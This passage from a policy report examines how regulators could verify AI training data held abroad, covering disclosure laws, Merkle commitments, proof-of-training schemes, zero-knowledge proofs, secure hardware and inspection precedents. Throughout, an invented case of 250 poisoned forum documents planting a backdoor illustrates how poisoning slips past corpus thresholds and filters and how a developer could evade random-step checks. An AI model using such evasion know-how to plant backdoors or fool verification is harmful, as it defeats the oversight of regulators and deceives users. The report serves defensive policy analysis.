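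China's thresholds would not catch the documents either, even if reviewers and software recognized every poisoned document they checked. The thresholds limit how much bad content a corpus contains, and a poisoning attack can work with a tiny amount. The forum would pass the test of individual sources because 250 poisoned documents out of 20,000 is 1.25%, and the limit is 5%. People reading 4,000 random items would have about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing a poisoned one. The software check would cover 100 million documents, about 25 of them poisoned, but the corpus could have two million failures in that sample and still pass.

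| Rule | Does it apply if the developer trained abroad? | Would it reveal the 250 documents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | No, though a full domain list could confirm a suspicion about the forum |
| EU Annex XI documentation | Yes, except for most openly licensed models | Not by itself, but the AI Office could follow up a tip |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes, if Californians can use the system | No |
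| China's corpus standard | Yes, if the service is offered to the public there | Very unlikely, and the corpus would still pass |
| Japan's Principles Code | It covers foreign companies but is voluntary | Only if the developer agreed to answer about a suspect address |
| Presumption of use | Partly, because it doesn't settle which country's law applies | No |
| List of works, as in AB 412 | It could, if tied to sales in the state | Only if it included web addresses and someone suspected the forum |

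### Ways around the rules

A developer that wants to hide its sources can most easily do so by answering vaguely. This takes almost no effort, and no regulator seems to have punished a company for it yet, so the developer has little reason to move its data abroad because of these laws.

A developer can also keep its model out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding a model avoids the disclosure duty but gives up the customers, so it makes more sense for a free or minor product than for a company's main one. Regulators in that market then get no disclosure about a model their citizens may still encounter through foreign websites.

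Models that a company uses only internally are mostly outside these laws. AB 2013 covers systems available to the public, and the AI Act generally excludes models used purely for internal processes that don't affect other people's rights. A poisoned internal model could still do harm, for example by writing flawed code for the company's products. The EU form partly closes this gap by requiring developers to give some information about internal models that generated training data for a public model. That information can be minimal, as when OpenAI refers to "internal and third-party models" without naming them.

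When a model's weights are open, the company that offers it in Europe may not be the one that trained it. Suppose a developer abroad publishes a model's weights, and a French startup retrains the model so heavily that the startup becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's notice, the startup must name the original model but describe only the data it added. If the original developer published no summary, perhaps nobody in the EU will know what data the original model was trained on.

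AB 2013 has a similar problem. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the law may cover companies that materially modify other developers' models. Such a company would have to give Californians a summary of the training data, but it can't describe an original corpus it has never seen. Poisoned documents in that corpus can leave a backdoor in the weights, and a summary of only the later training could omit them.

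### What the summaries leave out

Orr argues that the main weakness of the disclosure laws is that even a complete list of sources would reveal little about why a developer chose them or how anyone could contest their inclusion. Outsiders don't know how companies' crawlers find new pages or which they save first. Orr points to research showing that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language websites. Companies later document a series of improvised decisions as if they were an orderly process.

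This criticism is most convincing for bias, where the harm often comes from a developer's decision. If a developer excluded most Swahili websites because its quality filter worked badly on them, a list of the remaining websites would not show why. The criticism also applies to some dangerous content. An auditor would want to know whether instructions for making a weapon stayed in the data because the filter missed them or because the developer decided they were useful for chemistry.

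Poisoned documents are different because the developer never decided to include them. An auditor who knew why the developer chose a forum would still learn nothing about the 250 documents an attacker posted there. The crawler's rules and filter settings would be more useful, since they show which planted pages could have got through.

Publishing every developer's filters would help honest researchers find weaknesses, but it would also let attackers test planted content before posting it. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would survive the filters for Dolma 3 because those filters were public, and an attacker could run the same test. There is a good case for giving the exact settings to regulators in the Annex XI documentation and publishing the names of datasets, archive versions and domains, which are much less useful for getting past a filter.

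## Can cryptographic proofs show what a model was trained on, wherever it was trained?

Disclosure laws mostly produce descriptions of a corpus that outsiders have to take on trust. Cryptography can reduce how much they have to trust, and an official in London can check a proof that a developer produced in Tokyo. Developers can already prove, with little computation, that a particular document belongs to a fixed corpus. Proving that they trained a model on that corpus and nothing else is much harder, and nobody seems to have done it for a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

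### Committing to a corpus

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a dataset or model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a secure commitment must reveal nothing about the contents and must prevent the developer from passing off different contents later. Most commitments use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

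Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, describe how to commit to a whole dataset with a structure called a Merkle tree:

1. The developer hashes every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number.
3. It repeats the second step until only one hash, the root, is left.

The developer then publishes the root, ideally before training starts, so that it can't tailor the corpus afterward. To prove later that a document is in the corpus, it gives the auditor the document and the neighboring hash at each level of the tree, while the rest of the corpus can stay in country B. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the published root. The proof needs about log₂(*n*) hashes for a corpus of *n* documents, so a billion documents require about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

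The proof reveals the hash of one neighboring document, so someone who guessed what that document was could confirm the guess. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

Proving that a document is absent takes more work, because it could be anywhere in the tree. If the developer sorts the document hashes in numerical order, it can show the two adjacent hashes that the missing one would fall between. The auditor also needs to know that the whole list is sorted. For a billion documents the list is only about 32 gigabytes, so the developer could send all of it. Even then, the auditor learns only that this exact file is missing, because a copy with one extra space would have a different hash.

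A published root doesn't show that the developer trained on the corpus, because the developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on another one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, describes a less obvious trick, in which a developer first trains on data it has scraped privately and then continues training on the trust's data.

Xu and colleagues also propose a training ledger, which records the documents used at each step and a commitment to the resulting weights. Each entry contains a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so an auditor can detect later edits. But the ledger can't show that the developer performed the training it describes. The audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose would likewise let an auditor check that nobody had changed an entry, but not that the entry was true when it was written.

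### Tying the model to the corpus

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's procedure, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the paper proposes statistical tests that need less. These tests provide less certainty than the word "proof" suggests.

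Training software uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Choi and colleagues first require the developer to derive these numbers from the hashes of the documents. Changing one document then changes the order of all of them, so a developer can't finish training and then invent a different dataset that fits the checkpoints.

The verifier next uses the fact that a model predicts text especially well just after training on it. Each checkpoint should do best on the data that the developer claims to have used immediately before saving it. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The verifier can also rerun any stretch of training that looks suspicious.

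In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the procedure caught simulated developers who had joined two training runs or skipped data they claimed to have used. It did much worse when developers trained on data they hadn't declared, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. The verifier could find this data by rerunning the right stretch of training, but would probably miss a modest amount hidden in a few stretches. Choi and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, two of the main things auditors look for.

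The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, so the method doesn't help an auditor if the developer refuses access to them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the verifier only hashes and running the tests on a computer cluster that can't communicate with the outside world.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it produced certain weights by running a certain training program on the corpus with the published root. The official in London could check the proof without seeing the corpus or the weights, and without having to trust the developer, a chip company or another government.

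*zkDL* (2023) describes its proof as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is extremely slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a three-month training run, the proof would take about 250 years on the same hardware.

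The proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for fast, approximate calculations, while the proofs use exact arithmetic, often on much larger numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because it processes the model one layer at a time.

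Developers can save time by proving less. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The work required doesn't depend on how many steps the training took, and the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. But a good score on the auditor's inputs doesn't show what else the developer trained on.

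*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that random checks could make proofs affordable for the largest models. It cites an earlier estimate that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, and estimates that its own design would add only 2% to 10%. The developer would publish hashes of its corpus, starting weights and model design before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. A separate device would record hashes of the traffic between servers, so that the developer couldn't invent a training run. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results match the published hashes.

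Nobody has built this system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centers. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both are increasingly important to leading systems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more cautious and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. Even the cheaper design would need either a device in country B installed by someone the auditor trusts or a network card there running software the auditor trusts, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of distance.

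### Asking questions about a hidden corpus

Zero-knowledge proofs could also let an auditor query a corpus without seeing it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which does this for small models. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor then sends a question as a short program. The developer runs it on the hidden data and returns the answer, with a proof that the committed files were used.

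In one example of ZkAudit's use, a copyright owner asks whether the training data contains anything resembling a particular picture. The audit compares numerical descriptions of the images, so it can find altered copies that a hash would miss. It cost $108 for 1,020 flower photographs, or about ten cents each. At that price, checking a billion items would cost roughly $100 million, although text would need a different calculation and proof software has improved since 2024. Tests of ZkAudit covered only image classifiers and a simple recommender system.

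The London official could use such a system to ask how many documents came from a certain forum, or whether any contained a suspected trigger phrase. Because the answer could be a single number, a developer might be more willing to provide it than to hand over the files. The system might also make an audit easier in a country such as China, whose Data Security Law restricts giving locally stored data to foreign authorities, though it is unclear whether the law would treat the answer as data.

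The developer still has to agree to each question and would presumably refuse one that revealed too much. The official also needs to know what to ask. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, because it would correctly prove that a model was trained on a poisoned corpus. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits done on request, while random checks work better for large volumes and secure hardware works better when the parties trust it.

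### Training Witnesses

The most practical system so far, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), gives up some certainty to gain speed. A program called the prover runs alongside training and produces a certificate of what happened. The trainer, who may be dishonest, controls the training code, the data and the computer. The verifier checks the certificate afterward and doesn't need powerful hardware.

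The certificate is a chain of signed records. The first fixes the starting weights and the training code, and the system limits the code's size so that a developer can't hide a dataset inside it. Each later record covers one training step and contains hashes of the data used, fingerprints of the weights before and after, and fingerprints of the optimizer state, the running figures that help determine how far to adjust each weight. Every record includes a hash of the previous one, and the program signs it with a key it uses only once. A developer therefore can't delete a step without being detected. It also can't add training between steps, because each step must start with the weights the previous one produced.

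Saving every weight at every step would be too slow, so the program computes a much smaller summary, called a sketch. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results. A change to the weights could go undetected if it cancelled out in all of those directions, but it would have to alter many weights at once.

The sketches show which weights the developer had before and after a step, but not whether the declared data produced the change. To check that, the program repeats some of the steps with the declared data and compares the results with the record. It chooses whether to check each step using a random number generated from that step's record, after the step has been recorded. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it checked 1% of the steps.

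In a simplified case where checking a false step always exposes it, a developer with *k* false steps escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the share of steps checked.

| False steps | Chance of escaping if 1% of steps are checked | Chance of escaping if 10% are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically zero |

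Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee than this. A check compares the sketch and the whole optimizer state, but it directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. A developer might therefore craft a change that passes even when the program checks that step. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model without changing its sketch, and the sketch still detected the changes. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out a better attack.

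The certificate also lets a verifier search for text. The program hashes every overlapping run of a fixed number of tokens in the training data, so the French publisher could hash a passage from one of its books and look for a match. If there is no match, and no false step went undetected, the developer did not train on that exact passage. Statistical tests on finished models can't show that a passage was absent from the training data. The search may give a developer that fears lawsuits a reason not to publish a certificate.

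Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, which they split across two chips, took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If the slowdown stayed the same for a $100 million training run, it would increase the cost by up to $19 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers would accept only a single-digit percentage overhead.

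The system almost always detected added, removed and substituted text when there was enough of it for an effective poisoning attack. Choi and colleagues' method was much less reliable at detecting additions. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly through training, which makes random checks more likely to find them. Suppose the invented developer wanted to hide 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If it added one document to each of 250 steps, it would escape detection about 8% of the time. If it put all 250 into one step, which would be possible even with the modest step size that Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2, it would escape 99% of the time. A backdoor planted in one step might fade during later training, but a copyright owner would care about copied text even if its effect on the model faded.

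The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. Liu and Sharma's mathematical argument assumes a cryptographically secure link between this program and the rest of the system. To save time, they built their working version with obfuscation instead, which makes the program's code very hard to read or change. The program runs on the trainer's own computer, where the trainer can freely study it and try to alter it. Liu and Sharma gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed. This is a useful first test, but they have not commissioned a professional security audit, and a large AI company could spend far longer on an attack.

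### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip, designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Through remote attestation, the chip can sign a statement identifying the software it is running, which a distant verifier can check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which an evaluator runs safety tests inside such a chip so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested and that nobody changed the results.

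The same approach could work for training. The protected software would load the corpus, check it against the published root, train the model and sign the weights. This would be far faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that the developer, which has physical access to the chip, hasn't broken the protection.

That trust is harder to establish between rival countries. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and a Chinese regulator might not accept a certificate that depends on an American one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for a mutually trusted processor by hashing all the information that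 enters and leaves a data center.

Attestation also identifies the software more reliably than the data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that secure hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a developer used. They combine the hardware with zero-knowledge proofs and a committed list of sources and licenses. Each fine-tuning step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, but they don't report the model's size, so it is hard to say how well the method would scale.

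### What happens before the commitment

A commitment preserves information whether or not it is true. If the contractor in country A labels a pirated book as licensed or records a false web address for it, and the developer then hashes that record, every later proof will be consistent with the false information.

Signed provenance records can help if they start early enough. C2PA, an industry standard, lets a camera sign a photograph together with its time and location. But cropping the picture breaks the link to that signature, and if the editing software signs the new version, the auditor has to trust the software too. Balan and colleagues found that current systems could not fully verify how developers extract and process raw data. As of 2025, they knew of no system that could verify every stage from the source to the chatbot's answer.

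*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes oracles, tools that can confirm that a program fetched data from a particular website. An oracle could show that the contractor downloaded a post from a certain forum, but not that the post was accurate or harmless. The 250 poisoned documents would pass because they did come from the forum. If the official later received a tip about the forum, the record would still make its documents easier to identify and their stated origin harder to dispute.

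None of these methods works well for existing models. Choi and colleagues' method needs the data order to be fixed before training, and a Witnesses certificate must be made during training. A developer that still has an old corpus could publish its root now, which would expose any later changes to the corpus but wouldn't prove that the developer had trained on it. The problem also affects new models, because developers often build them from old ones. A Witnesses certificate for the new model covers only the additional training, and the starting weights could already contain a backdoor. Liu and Sharma require the verifier to have those weights, but even if a scan of them finds nothing, they could still contain a hidden trigger.

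Reworded text is another weakness. If an AI model rewrote the French publisher's books before training, a search for the original sentences will probably miss them, even though the certificate is accurate. ZkAudit's method of comparing similar items might find the rewritten books, but it would take much more computation than looking up a hash, and the auditor would have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

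Even a perfect proof of what a developer trained on would not show that the training was legal or that the model is safe. A court would still have to decide whether copying the French publisher's books was lawful in the country where it happened. The invented developer doesn't know about the poisoned documents, so it could honestly commit to its corpus, train on exactly those files and receive a valid certificate for a model with a backdoor.

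## How could inspectors check training data held in another country?

Inspectors can travel to the training data or search it through a secure computer, so that only their findings need to cross the border. Lawyers for the New York Times have already searched OpenAI's training data this way, and US regulators have inspected accounting papers and drug trials abroad. AI safety inspectors have no equally clear right to see a chatbot's training data.

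### The New York Times inspection

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to know how much of their work OpenAI had used for training. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let outsiders view its training data until it reached an agreement with a group of authors in 2024. The publishers got similar terms that October in the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), which a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved.

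The publishers' lawyers and experts had to give five days' notice and work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or at another place OpenAI chose. They used a locked-down laptop connected to a host computer that held the data. OpenAI had to provide a directory of the data and adequate search tools. The lawyers and experts could leave searches running overnight, and could also bring their own software and files if OpenAI approved them.

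The visitors had to leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside. They could write down statistics, such as the number of matches a search found, but could not copy training data into their notes. To use an excerpt in a court filing, they had to request it from OpenAI, and the judge could settle any dispute. OpenAI could watch from outside the room to prevent copying, but had to provide an unmonitored room nearby.

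The same arrangement could work with the laptop in London and the host computer in Tokyo. It would be harder with a host in Shanghai, because Chinese guidance treats letting people abroad view data stored in China as an export of that data.

The inspection went badly at first. Dataconomy reports that in November 2024, after the publishers' teams had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the results on one of two virtual machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the publishers couldn't use them to trace their articles. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had requested the change that caused the problem and only needed to rerun its searches.

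The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) also complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. They then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. OpenAI's lawyer had told the court in September 2024 that the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The publishers now allege that OpenAI had already searched the data for their work.

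In July 2026 the news outlets asked the court to penalize OpenAI. OpenAI replied that they were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Whoever is right, the inspection was slow and expensive even though it took place within one country.

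Inspectors need an accurate catalog of the data as well as access to it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers had spent months seeking. According to the publishers, OpenAI then said that the set had been on the inspection machine for over a year.

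A safety auditor could copy most of the publishers' arrangement. The auditor could load fingerprints of known abuse images or a list of suspicious websites onto the secured computer, then leave with counts and a few excerpts. Ideally, the auditor would control the storage for search results, so that the developer's engineers couldn't erase them by accident. A neutral party should approve the software, because a developer that reviews it could learn what the auditor is looking for. The auditor would also need a way to check that the files were the ones the developer had trained on, which the publishers' terms did not provide.

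Other parts of the arrangement depended on the lawsuit. OpenAI had to preserve relevant evidence once the Times sued, and the judge could settle disputes and punish misconduct. But a judge could not recover the two book datasets that OpenAI had deleted in 2022. According to the judge, as quoted by Legal Reader, OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted.

The publishers also needed a separate agreement to inspect Microsoft's data. The *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) covered only data for post-training, the later stage of training, because Microsoft said it had played no part in the earlier stages. An auditor who visits only the developer could similarly miss files that a partner or contractor holds.

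### Audit papers in China

Accounting regulators have used the threat of lost market access to obtain records held in another country. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US exchanges. It reads the auditors' working papers to see whether they checked the accounts properly. For years, Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

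Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. Under the act, if the PCAOB could not fully inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company faced a ban on trading its shares in the United States, as Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* explains.

In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that Chinese authorities were preventing complete inspections. Yiu reports that about 170 Chinese companies were at risk of delisting. The following April, China's securities regulator withdrew a requirement that on-site inspections be conducted mainly by Chinese agencies, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and inspections in Hong Kong ran from September to November, according to the National Law Review.

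Two PCAOB teams spent about seven weeks at the Hong Kong offices of PwC and KPMG. According to Yiu, this was the first time Beijing had let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. TMTPost reports that the PCAOB chose the firms without consulting the Chinese government, saw complete audit papers and could interview the staff involved. In December, the PCAOB withdrew its earlier determination.

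The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) attributes this access to the leverage the Act created. The timing supports that explanation, since earlier efforts had failed for more than 15 years. The inspections were also useful, as the PCAOB reported in May 2023 that it had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed.

The agreement still depends on Chinese cooperation. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. In February 2026 the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be a main issue for the PCAOB's new leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026).

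A government with strict rules on handing over data may still let foreign inspectors check AI training data if its companies could otherwise lose customers or investors in the inspecting country. That threat would not work on a developer that has no customers or investors there.

### Foreign drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ignore evidence from uncooperative drug companies abroad, so it doesn't need a treaty to deal with them. Its rule 21 CFR 312.120 covers foreign trials that researchers ran without first filing an application with the agency. The FDA accepts data from these trials only if the researchers followed good clinical practice, a set of ethical and scientific standards, and the agency can validate the data, by on-site inspection where necessary.

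The company must describe how the researchers ensured the quality of the data and provide patients' case records if the FDA asks. It must generally keep the required records for two years after the agency decides whether to approve the drug. Inspectors can then compare the submitted results with the hospital's own files.

Inspectors who visit a site can find fraud that is not apparent from the submitted results. In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a company in Hyderabad that ran trials for drug makers. They found that staff had manipulated heart recordings for at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines.

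But inspectors never visit most trial sites. A 2010 report by the US health department's inspector general found that the FDA had inspected fewer than 1% of the foreign trial sites for drugs it approved in the 2008 fiscal year. A right to inspect can still deter fraud if companies can't predict which sites the agency will choose.

### Why a corpus is harder to inspect

A developer could copy its training data, delete everything from an embarrassing source and show inspectors the rest. This might take an afternoon, and there would be no bank or hospital records to contradict the edited version. Faking audit papers or a drug trial is also possible, but usually requires several people to keep many separate records consistent.

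| | Audit papers | Foreign drug trials | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the records? | The audit firm, for seven years | The drug company, generally for two years after the FDA's decision | Usually nobody, unless there is a lawsuit |
| What can inspectors compare them with? | Bank statements, invoices and the client's accounts | Hospital files and patients | Old web pages, which may have changed, and training records |
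| What happens if inspectors can't get access? | The listed company can face a trading ban | The FDA can disregard the trial | In the EU, possibly a fine or a sales ban, if the law covers the corpus |

Drug regulators also have a set point at which to check, because a company needs approval before it can sell a new drug. In most countries a developer can release a chatbot without approval, so an inspector may not ask for the corpus until years after training.

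Because data is easy to copy, a developer could deposit a sealed copy of its corpus with a trusted organization before releasing the model, for little more than the cost of storage. If the developer later showed inspectors an edited version, they could find the changes by comparing it with the deposited copy. As with a commitment, inspectors would still need evidence that the model was trained on the deposited data.

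### What governments have agreed on AI

Several governments have institutes that test AI models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes. Its members share testing methods and have run joint tests, including some on how AI agents behave in different languages. Membership gives an institute no power to enter a data center in another member's country.

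The UK government signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and that September the US and UK agreed in a technology deal that their institutes should work together. None of these agreements appears to give an institute the right to search a training corpus. Voluntary access can also be narrow, as it was in the 2026 outside investigation of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI limited the researchers to seven agreed questions and could remove any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal and colleagues.

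Two American bills introduced in 2025 would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program. The government could ask them for training data, code and weights, and they could not deploy a system without complying. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records without first suing, but only to find out whether a developer had used their works. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

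Under Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, outside bodies that certify certain high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, must already be given full access to the training datasets where they need it. This access can be remote, subject to security safeguards. The rule doesn't cover chatbots as such, but the EU could extend it to general-purpose AI models, which would settle whether the Commission's existing powers cover those models' training data.

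Inspectors could travel less if countries accepted each other's inspections. The EU and the United States already do this for many inspections of drug factories. The EU's AI Act allows certification bodies in other countries to assess high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with those countries. No such agreement seems to exist for inspecting the training data of general-purpose models. Regulators would first need to agree on what counts as an adequate search, since an inspector who looked for pirated books might not have looked for pages planted to manipulate the model.

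### Protecting the inspectors

An inspector who searches a corpus may handle pirated books, private information or illegal images, so the safe harbors that Brundage and colleagues recommend would matter here too. Recent proposals on illegal images cover only part of the problem. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorized testers check whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material, but this concerns a model's output rather than its training data. In the United States, the PROACTIV AI Data Act of 2025 would encourage developers to screen their training data for such images and limit the liability of those who follow federal guidance, but it is aimed at developers rather than outside inspectors.

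The country holding the data would have to give foreign inspectors legal protection. The two governments could name the authorized inspectors in advance and agree on who may open a file suspected of being illegal.

### A minimum inspection right

A useful inspection right would start by requiring the developer to keep the corpus. The developer should publish a cryptographic hash of the corpus before training, as a commitment to its contents, and keep the files for a fixed period, perhaps the seven years that apply to audit papers. Inspectors need the files because they can't search a hash. A developer legally required to delete some files should at least keep their web addresses and fingerprints.

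The developer should also name everyone who holds part of the record, including contractors and cloud providers, and its contracts should require them to cooperate. In the invented case, the inspectors would need the crawl logs in country A as well as the corpus in country B.

Inspectors then need a secure place to run their own searches, with an accurate catalog and a searchable index of the data. They should be able to choose questions without the developer's approval and report dangerous findings to a safety agency. Someone has to settle disputes quickly, as the judge did in the Times case. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, and that body could also set rules for these searches.

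Finally, a developer that refuses an inspection should lose access to the market. This should apply even when a foreign government blocks the inspection, because otherwise a developer could choose a country that will refuse on its behalf. The American law on audit papers works this way. The penalty would have much less effect on a developer that gives away its weights, since people could keep downloading them from foreign websites.

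If the UK had this right and the safety official in London received a tip about the forum, the official could search the corpus in country B for the forum's documents and would probably find a poisoned one after reading a few hundred. The right would help much less without a tip or another clue.

### Trade secrets, cost and state security

Developers would object that inspections could reveal their data sources and filtering methods. A secure room prevents bulk copying, but an inspector can remember a clever filtering method and later join a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They would also let companies publish edited reports while some regulators receive the full version. These measures reduce the risk enough that trade secrecy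 seems a better reason to restrict inspections than to refuse them.

Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping training text. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up roughly 60 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical cloud price, storing it for ten years would cost about $144,000. Video and unfiltered web pages take up far more space, but a developer that used a public archive could record which version it used instead of storing another copy.

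OpenAI made a stronger argument about cost in 2025, when a court ordered it to preserve ChatGPT's output. It said full compliance would require a "massive project" to rebuild parts of its data systems, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*. That argument applies less to a finished training corpus, which doesn't grow every day as chat logs do. Staff time is likely to be the larger expense in an inspection, as the Times case suggests, so regulators could limit full inspections to the largest developers and cases with a specific concern.

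State security is the hardest objection to answer. A government might worry that foreign inspectors would gather intelligence, or that a corpus contained sensitive documents. It would probably also demand the right to inspect in return, and the United States is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into an American developer's data center. The two sides could use a third location, as the PCAOB did in Hong Kong, or have local inspectors run searches that the foreign regulator chooses.

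If a government still refused, the inspecting country would have to decide whether to ban the model. A ban would also hurt the country's own businesses if they relied on the model, and the developer would know this. The EU or the United States could threaten a ban more credibly than the UK, because a developer would lose far more customers by leaving those markets.
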